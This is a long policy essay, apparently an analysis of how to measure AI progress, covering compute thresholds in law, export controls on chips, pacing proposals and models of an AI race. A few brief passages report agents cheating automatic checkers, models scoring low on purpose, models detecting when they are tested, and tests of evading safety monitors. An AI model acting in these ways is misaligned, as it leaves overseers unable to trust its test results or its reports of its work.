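### Many workers or better ones?

Price-performance would matter more than peak capability for automating research if a thousand cheap agents could replace a few excellent ones, but Cotra doubts that they could do so that easily. She uses a tenfold gain in labour to mean every researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

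Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, has discussed how far a surge in code can raise research output. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant and free, output could only double. If the two can partly replace each other, the gain can be larger. How well they replace each other has a large effect on the answer, as the invented case of ten times the labour and no extra compute for experiments shows:

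| How labour and experiments combine, with equal weight | Research output |
|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | no change |
| Partial substitutes (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 times |

The best case for large numbers of agents comes from work that can be scored automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults such as deception out of a model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the benchmarks and tried again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve the results.

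Running many copies helps there because a benchmark can identify the best attempt with almost no effort. METR's staff had to judge the quality of a new evaluation themselves, so a thousand poor proposals would only have given them more to read. Automatic scoring also encourages cheating, as the theorem-proving agents showed, and more copies mean more chances for one of them to find a flaw in the checker. The evidence so far suggests that cheap copies can replace better ones in the searchable parts of AI research, but that peak capability still matters most for choosing what to search for.

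### Counting research labour

A better measure for loss of control might be how much research labour a company's internal models supply. It would combine ability, cost and quantity, and cover models that no public ranking includes.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers working 40 hours a week and 20,000 agents that run continuously. The agents work 3.36 million hours a week, 84 times as many as the staff. If an agent's hour is worth 1% of a researcher's, the agents raise total labour by 84%. If it is worth 10%, total labour is more than nine times what the staff supply alone. The result depends heavily on the value of an agent's hour, which is harder to measure than the number of agents.

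To compute the measure, an outsider would need to know how much compute the company gives to research agents, how many agents that supports, and how much of their work the staff use. The outsider would also need the number of human researchers, the compute set aside for experiments, and the internal models' scores on hard research tasks. Companies publish only small parts of this. For example, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats the figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, but this is hard to convert into labour without knowing how much the tasks matter.

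The public summaries can be vague about the most important number. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

Full publication could show rivals which methods worked and let them copy those methods. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. But the total labour supplied by AI, as a multiple of the human staff's, would reveal much less than the data behind it. An evaluator with inside access could calculate and publish that multiple, and state what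 the company had removed.

METR has already run a pilot assessment of internal agents with four competing companies (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026), but there is still no common method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

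Research labour can't fill that gap, because it doesn't measure what a model is inclined to do. But it can give warning that a company's models are about to improve faster than its safety assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why a separate warning is useful. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

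## Which measure should compute governance use?

Training compute is becoming a weaker guide to which models are most capable, but the number of chips a company or country has is still a good guide to how much work it can do with AI. Rules based on compute are therefore better at limiting deployed capability than at identifying the best models, which is the purpose of most such laws.

Governments regulate AI through chips because chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or people. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published method, and engineers can change jobs. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and satellites can detect large data centres.

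Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. The assumption is that the models trained with the most compute are the most capable. Officials use export controls to restrict which foreign companies can get advanced chips. They assume that a country short of chips will fall behind, but rarely specify on which measure. Supporters of newer proposals to limit how fast capabilities grow disagree about what to measure.

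### The thresholds in current law

| Law | Training compute (operations) | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | over 10^25 | the European Commission can add models below the line |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | over 10^26 | heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | over 10^26 | a similar revenue test, added by amendment |

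The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose this risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its benchmark results or because it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU.

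California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Any developer of a model above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases the model, and those with enough revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, used $100 million of spending on compute as its financial test instead of revenue, and also covered cheaper models distilled from frontier ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

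A training run of 10^26 operations is large but no longer exceptional. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and might average 40% of that in training. At that rate, 32,000 H100s would take about three months to do 10^26 operations, and 3,200 would take the same time to do 10^25.

### Frontier models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Outside estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN on the forum LessWrong (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

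If the operations add up as Kaplan describes, Anthropic could release most of its models without the report that SB 53 requires for each frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the law if any of its models exceeded the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for the possibility that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. The threshold may still cover the best model while leaving out others that are nearly as capable.

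Thresholds become outdated because training gets more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 / g^t after t years. At a sixfold yearly gain, it will need 10^25 after about 15 months. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law 14 months ago. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations then would need about 1.2 × 10^25 now.

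The erosion is probably slower for small training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient. Efficiency gains measured on frontier models may therefore overstate how much a small developer can do.

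Legislators could update the threshold every year, but they would first have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training gets more efficient. One meant to cover only the largest training runs, where new abilities tend to appear first, has to rise as compute budgets grow, recently by about fivefold a year.

| September of | To keep covering the same capability | To keep covering only the largest runs |
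|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

By 2028, a threshold that falls to keep covering models with a given ability would include a training run that 150 H100s could finish in three months, which many universities could afford. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out more and more models with that ability, and covers more and more developers who are far from the frontier.

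backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on inspecting large data centres. One such plan, Plan A, would make better algorithms public because it assumes inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs fewer chips than the plan's designers thought, a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. He guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would cut this to about 10^26, which still needs a large cluster.

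### Testing something other than training compute

Lawmakers could instead use capability tests, company size, inference compute or the number of users. The three invented developers from the start show how differently these measures can rank companies. A solves 90% of tasks at $10 an attempt and handles 1 million attempts a day. B solves 75% at $0.50 and handles 3 million, while C solves 70% at $1 and handles 20 million. On a harder set of tasks, A solves 40% and B and C solve none.

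Suppose A trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations and C, using older methods, trained its model with 2 × 10^26. B has better algorithms and needed only 4 × 10^25. Each customer makes ten attempts a day, and inference compute is proportional to what customers pay.

| Would the rule cover the developer? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations in training | yes | no | yes |
| Solves some of the harder tasks | yes | no | no |
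| Over $500 million in yearly revenue | yes ($3.7 billion) | yes ($548 million) | yes ($7.3 billion) |
| Over a quarter of the three developers' inference compute | yes (32%) | no (5%) | yes (63%) |
| Over a million users | no (100,000) | no (300,000) | yes (2 million) |

The training threshold covers C but not B, although B has the better model. Efficient developers gain the most from a rule based on training compute.

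Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but they can be run only after a model is built. They are also expensive, and developers can deliberately get low scores or make little effort to bring out a model's abilities. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result less reliable.

Company size is much easier to check, especially for companies that publish accounts. But B's revenue is only just above the threshold. If B cut its price by 10% and sold the same number of attempts, its revenue would fall to $493 million and the rule would no longer cover it, even though it was doing the same work. A revenue test also leaves out a company that keeps a powerful model for its own research and sells nothing. Research spending would be a better test for such a company, but outsiders can rarely see it. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year,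 which is slow for this industry. Moonshot was earning about $1 billion a year by October 2026, but its duties under the law in 2026 depend on its 2025 revenue.

Inference compute is a good measure for dangers that grow with the number of runs, such as loss of control, if it includes the agents a company runs for itself. It can't capture the use of an open-weight model that other people run on their own chips. A test based on users covers only C, which makes sense for harms to consumers but leaves out A, the only developer whose model can do the hardest work.

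How a law combines its tests also matters. California applies its heaviest duties only to developers who pass both the compute test and the revenue test, so they don't apply to B. In the EU, the Commission could designate B's model based on its benchmark scores, even though it used less compute than C's.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as an easy-to-apply first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins, and a regulator can check the figure without access to the model. They argued for using a threshold to select models for a closer look, then using other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what safeguards those models need.

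This is still the best argument for thresholds, but it holds only if the filter misses very few dangerous models. Including a harmless one does little harm, because a closer look can clear it. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that 10^26 is now too high for this purpose. The EU's 10^25 probably still covers most of the year's Claude models, though backslashN quotes Anthropic as having used "considerably less" than 10^26 in many cases. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

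Outsiders can't easily check how much compute a developer used. Nesov had estimated that training the Claude Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, and halved the estimate after the disclosure. The number format also affects the count. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the laws count operations in any format. The same chips, running for the same three months, could therefore perform more than 10^26 operations in one format and well under that in the other. A regulator needs the developer's own records, and perhaps an auditor to read them.

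### Three aims for export controls

US officials have used export controls to hold back China's best models, raise Chinese developers' costs and limit how much AI China can run. These goals correspond to peak capability, price-performance and deployed capability, and the controls have worked better for some than for others.

Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a data centre in another country. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said its latest rule, which took effect on 19 November, would stop companies from getting round the restrictions by remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant"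 compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence too, unless the end user is American.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Those chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A limit that low restricts experiments and serving customers as well as large training runs. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

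The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the chips are, which fits the case for counting deployed capability by operator. It also formally repealed most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

#### Holding back the best model

The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. A developer's latest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Slower releases would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before.

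DeepSeek's experience in 2025 also suggests that chips restrict training. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's for inference.

But China now has enough chips for a final training run. Huawei's Horinger site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, so it could do 10^26 operations in about five weeks if its chips reached the same 40% of their peak speed. Most of the year's Claude models took less compute than that. A developer also needs chips for experiments before the final run, and Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The controls have probably put China some months further behind, but they can't permanently keep a capability out of its reach. If the worry is criminals using open-weight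 models, such controls can only delay that by a few months.

#### Raising costs

The Horinger site draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power. A server full of H100s, which date from 2022, needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The extra 0.8 kilowatts adds up to about 7,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $560 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site cost about $79,000 per H100's worth to build, so the extra electricity adds little to the total cost.

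The prices of Chinese models don't show much sign of higher costs either. In August DeepSeek V4 Flash was the cheapest model at its capability level. By November Chinese models had lost that position, but mostly because OpenAI had improved its smaller models and cut prices. Chip shortages also pushed Chinese developers to find methods that need fewer chips.

#### Limiting how much China can run

Export controls have had their largest effect on the volume of compute. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, and Huawei is likely to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. Developers can't copy a rival's chips the way they can learn from its published methods or outputs.

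Huawei's chips are more useful for serving models than for training them. TechNode reported in December that DeepSeek uses Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for a substantial share of V4.1 Flash's live traffic. This shows that Chinese chips can serve customers, and every request they handle frees Nvidia capacity for training. They don't solve the shortage, because V4.1 Flash's traffic on OpenRouter alone would need between 3,300 and 33,000 chips, and Huawei's customers compete for a small supply.

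The remote-access rule limits training more effectively than it limits running models for customers. It counts the chips in a single data centre, or in several that operate as one, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres without reaching the threshold. Ten separate sites would be poorly suited to a large training run, because its chips have to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for answering customers, because each request can run at a single site. The control also depends on what the exporter knows about the final use, which a smuggler would conceal.

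### Limits on the pace of progress

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation with a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He still rejects a pause and wants to keep export controls on China. Any such limit needs a measure that companies can't easily dodge and that can reveal a problem before a dangerous model is in use.

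#### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.69, perplexity is about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

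Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data. He wants developers to agree on common limits, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from the 0.90 of OpenAI's o3 to 0.69, which is within that range, would take almost ten years at the old pace and about 16 months at the new one.

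Loss is a poor measure of what a finished model can do. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, sets out Kaplan's evidence, which comes mostly from OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

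The first three have almost the same loss, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in their scores. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push companies toward smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage, but one splits it into 125 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem.

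A company could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a capable model that gives every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss is infinite, so it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. They worry more that companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them. Capabilities could then jump if the limit ended or a rival stole the methods. They still support a limit on loss as part of a broader set of rules.

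#### Waiting periods and research compute

Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

A two-week wait before a company's researchers and agents can use a new model probably has little effect on the speed of research. Suppose a new model arrives every ten weeks and lets research run at twice its normal speed, compared with 1.8 times for the previous model. With a 14-day wait, research averages 1.96 times normal speed, only 2% slower than with no wait. With a 60-day wait, it is about 9% slower. Longer waits would matter more if each new model brought a bigger improvement. Enforcing a wait would require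 a record of which models the company's researchers and agents used, and when.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute used to improve capabilities. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. In their illustration, research that improves capabilities falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and the share serving customers rises from about a fifth to about half. Such a limit would slow the growth of peak capability but leave more compute for deployment, so it suits people who worry more about the next model's capability than about the number of copies of the current one. The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research,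 since safety work often makes models more useful too.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks domestic limits like Amodei's can't provide enough time. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow this without an international deal.

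#### A limit on capability itself

Kaplan prefers a measure of the finished model, such as an index of benchmark scores. Faisal reports that Kaplan would combine it with tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders can't use.

Epoch AI's index can illustrate such a limit. Its top score has risen by about 14 points a year. If developers had agreed in June 2026 not to exceed that pace, a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 11.5 points above the June record, would have had to wait until about April 2027 instead of arriving in November. But the margin of error on a single model's score can span five points, or about four months of progress at that pace. It could therefore be unclear whether a model exceeds the limit, and the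 agreement would have to specify whether such a model can go ahead.

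## How does the choice of measure shape an AI race?

Rivals in a race respond to how large they think the gap between them is and to what they think the winner will get. Published rankings influence their view of the gap. How technology turns into power shapes their view of the prize and determines which ranking they should watch.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team.

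In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. They call e enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, sets how much ability counts. When µ is large, teams tend to be far apart in ability, and cutting corners on safety rarely changes who wins.

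The solution is the set of safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose all the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team must lower its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when

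s = Δ / e

so the leader can be that safe, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to overtake. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

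| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

An AI race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity between teams is high, the race is most dangerous if every team's capability is known to all, because teams that learn they are close cut their precautions. When enmity is lower and teams differ little in ability, the race is safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

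### What a published ranking does

AI companies know roughly how good their own models are, and they learn from a ranking how good their rivals' models are. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, µ is 2 and the leader's capability is 1.6. Without a ranking, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If a ranking shows that its rival is at 0.4, the leader can choose complete safety. If it shows a rival at 1.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.1.

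In this model, a report that the gap has closed is dangerous even if it is true. Real rankings can also be wrong, and a false report of a close race would do the same damage. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the first atomic bomb. The American government didn't know how far Germany's bomb project had got, which helps explain why it put speed ahead of safety. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

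The highest score always wins in the original model. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so a team with a small lead may still lose. The chance that team i beats team j is

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where k is a team's score, m is how decisive a lead is, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.7, not enmity. With a lead of 0.1, the better team wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 50. Public knowledge of capabilities turns out to be safer than private knowledge unless small leads are very decisive. Some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less, and this outweighs the harm done when others learn that they are close.

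In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can see the state of a race. The 338 participants, in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Seeing an opponent choose the unsafe option nearly doubled the odds that a participant would do so in the next round. Participants who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead.

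Those findings come from exploratory analysis. The data supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and participants' attitudes to risk. A game played for small payments is also very different from a decision by a company's board. But the results give some reason to worry about the follower's reaction to a ranking as well as the leader's.

A ranking is useful in these models only if it measures what decides the race. If the prize goes to whoever first builds a very advanced system, the relevant measure is peak capability, including that of unreleased systems. A table of prices or downloads could still alarm a government, but it would be a poor guide to who will finish first.

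### What does the winner get?

Enmity in the model is largely a judgment about how much a team loses by coming second. Analysts of AI disagree sharply about this.

On the first-to-arrive view, the first country or company to reach very advanced AI gains an advantage that its rivals can't undo. The best argument for this view is that AI can speed up AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models become good enough to triple the pace of research. By the time the follower's models reach that point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace. The lag is still six months, but the gap in capability has tripled. The lead becomes lasting if the leader can use its advantage during those months to protect its position or hold the follower back.

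Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it. It also argues that a government with a new model could use the model's military abilities "in weeks, not years".

On the wide-adoption view, power comes from using a technology across a whole economy, which takes decades. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic published in ChinAI. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines more than ten general-purpose technologies, those with uses in almost every industry, and finds that they all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and it mainly affected communication, transport and logistics rather than producing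 spectacular new weapons.

Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology, and Ding thinks this will also be true of AI. He cites an OpenAI team of three engineers that built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written work. An army or a national economy would have far more to reorganise. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a rival eight months behind will have equally good models long before the difference matters.

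Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", noting that its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. Anyone who thinks adoption decides the contest can therefore still expect the United States to win.

The best objection to the historical argument came from a reader who replied that Ding's post doesn't take seriously the possibility of AI improving very quickly by helping to build its successors. AI agents might also do some of the work of reorganising a company, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. The first-to-arrive view has a gap too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in models becomes military dominance, and why the United States should expect to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

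The two views correspond to different values of enmity, e. With a lead of 0.1 and e at 1, the leader's safety is only 0.1. If losing is a tenth as bad, the same lead allows complete safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar parameter, the winner's advantage W, to model two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium. If the race ends safely, the loser gets 1 − W. A government that comes to believe adoption will be slow should be more willing to take precautions, even if the gap between the countries stays the same.

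### What evidence would settle it?

Economic statistics offer one test of Ding's view. If AI spreads like electricity, productivity should rise slowly for years after the models become capable. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reported in May that the gains needed to justify AI investment had not yet appeared in the wider economy. In November, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from the previous year, at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years. Both reports fit Ding's view so far, but the best agents have been on sale for only a few months.

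Another test is whether the leader's advantage in capability grows once AI does much of its research. The first-to-arrive view predicts that it will, even if followers stay the same number of months behind. The evidence so far is limited to METR's estimate for one company, Anthropic, and followers may speed up in the same way when their own models improve.

The hardest thing to test is whether a leader could turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but that didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The precedent is weaker for AI, because a nuclear weapon doesn't help its owner invent the next one the way an AI system might.

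In hacking, a new ability can have effects almost immediately, because attackers can use a model the day it becomes available. The defenders' head start with Claude Mythos Preview was a benefit of being first, but it lasted only a few months.

The evidence so far favours Ding's view for the economy as a whole and the first-to-arrive view for some kinds of software attack, but it doesn't show which will matter more for national power. A government that has to plan for both needs to know who leads on peak capability and who is using AI widely.

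### Two national strategies

JPMorganChase describes the American and Chinese strategies as "different theories of how AI competition is won". The United States is betting on building the most capable models, mostly with money from private investors. J.P. Morgan's researchers estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. The government helps by speeding up energy permits for data centres and reducing regulation.

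China is betting on wide use of AI. In its 2017 AI plan, it aimed to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI+" programme of August 2025 put adoption at the centre of policy. Luong argues that using AI in factories also produces data that developers can use to improve their models. Export controls on chips don't stop this, because much of it happens on ordinary industrial equipment.

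The state also tries to keep computing cheap. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes central control over where data centres go, a national network that lets companies use idle capacity, and a policy of moving heavy computing to energy-rich western provinces. According to Luong, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered cloud providers electricity discounts of up to 50%. China's foreign ministry has a programme to share open-weight models and technical expertise with developing countries.

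These descriptions exaggerate the contrast. Anthropic and the Trump administration both want to promote exports of American AI, and the administration's AI Action Plan supports open models. In China, Brookings notes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, both talk about artificial general intelligence.

A more basic objection is that China emphasises cheap models because it can't get enough chips. Luong says it is unclear whether the strategy reflects preference or necessity, and Brookings thinks it reflects some of each. Chinese companies also have less money. Brookings reports in another article that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four biggest American spenders will average about $160 billion each in 2026.

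China's emphasis on adoption seems to have been a choice. Its 2017 plan already called for open sharing and for AI in manufacturing, health care and transport, five years before Washington's first controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 also suggest a choice, since a government interested only in the best models would have had little reason to impose them.

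Chinese developers seem to focus on efficiency more out of necessity than preference. A company that preferred small, cheap models would not have built one as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot also reportedly expects delays without access to Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that it is using all the computing power it can get. With more chips, Chinese developers would probably spend more on peak capability while the government continued to promote adoption. Their current low prices are therefore weak evidence that they have given up on building the best model.

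### One gap, opposite policies

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are now used in arguments about policy. In July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (Chow notes that his newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba.) Epoch AI's index, however, put Kimi K3 four to five months behind. Chow wrote that Washington must decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get more people abroad to use American AI. A gap of weeks makes these decisions look urgent but doesn't show what Washington should decide.

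Anthropic and some other American companies agree that the United States must stay at the frontier, but they want opposite export policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and claims that acting now could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", according to the news site HODL FM. JPMorganChase reports that other leading firms have told Washington that export restrictions cut the revenue they need to stay ahead. A narrow American lead can support either argument, since it could mean that the controls are too loose or that they have failed.

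Price comparisons tend to support arguments about adoption. Just before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Osaji urged the American side to understand that China was competing to have its models used everywhere. He cited prices of $1.71 per million tokens for Kimi K2.6 and $11.25 for GPT-5.5. The second price is almost seven times the first, but this compares only token prices, and the models differ in ability. He also cited an estimate that DeepSeek's models cost less than 1% as much as comparable American ones, but most of that advantage disappears when they are compared with American models that score about the same.

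Some people also argue against slowing down because they fear losing the lead. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a Treasury official who said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable.

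Someone who wants to slow down can argue that an estimated eight-month lead gives the leader time to spare, while someone who opposes slowing down can argue that eight months is too short to put at risk. Deciding between them also requires a view of what the follower would gain by catching up.

### Spending a lead on safety

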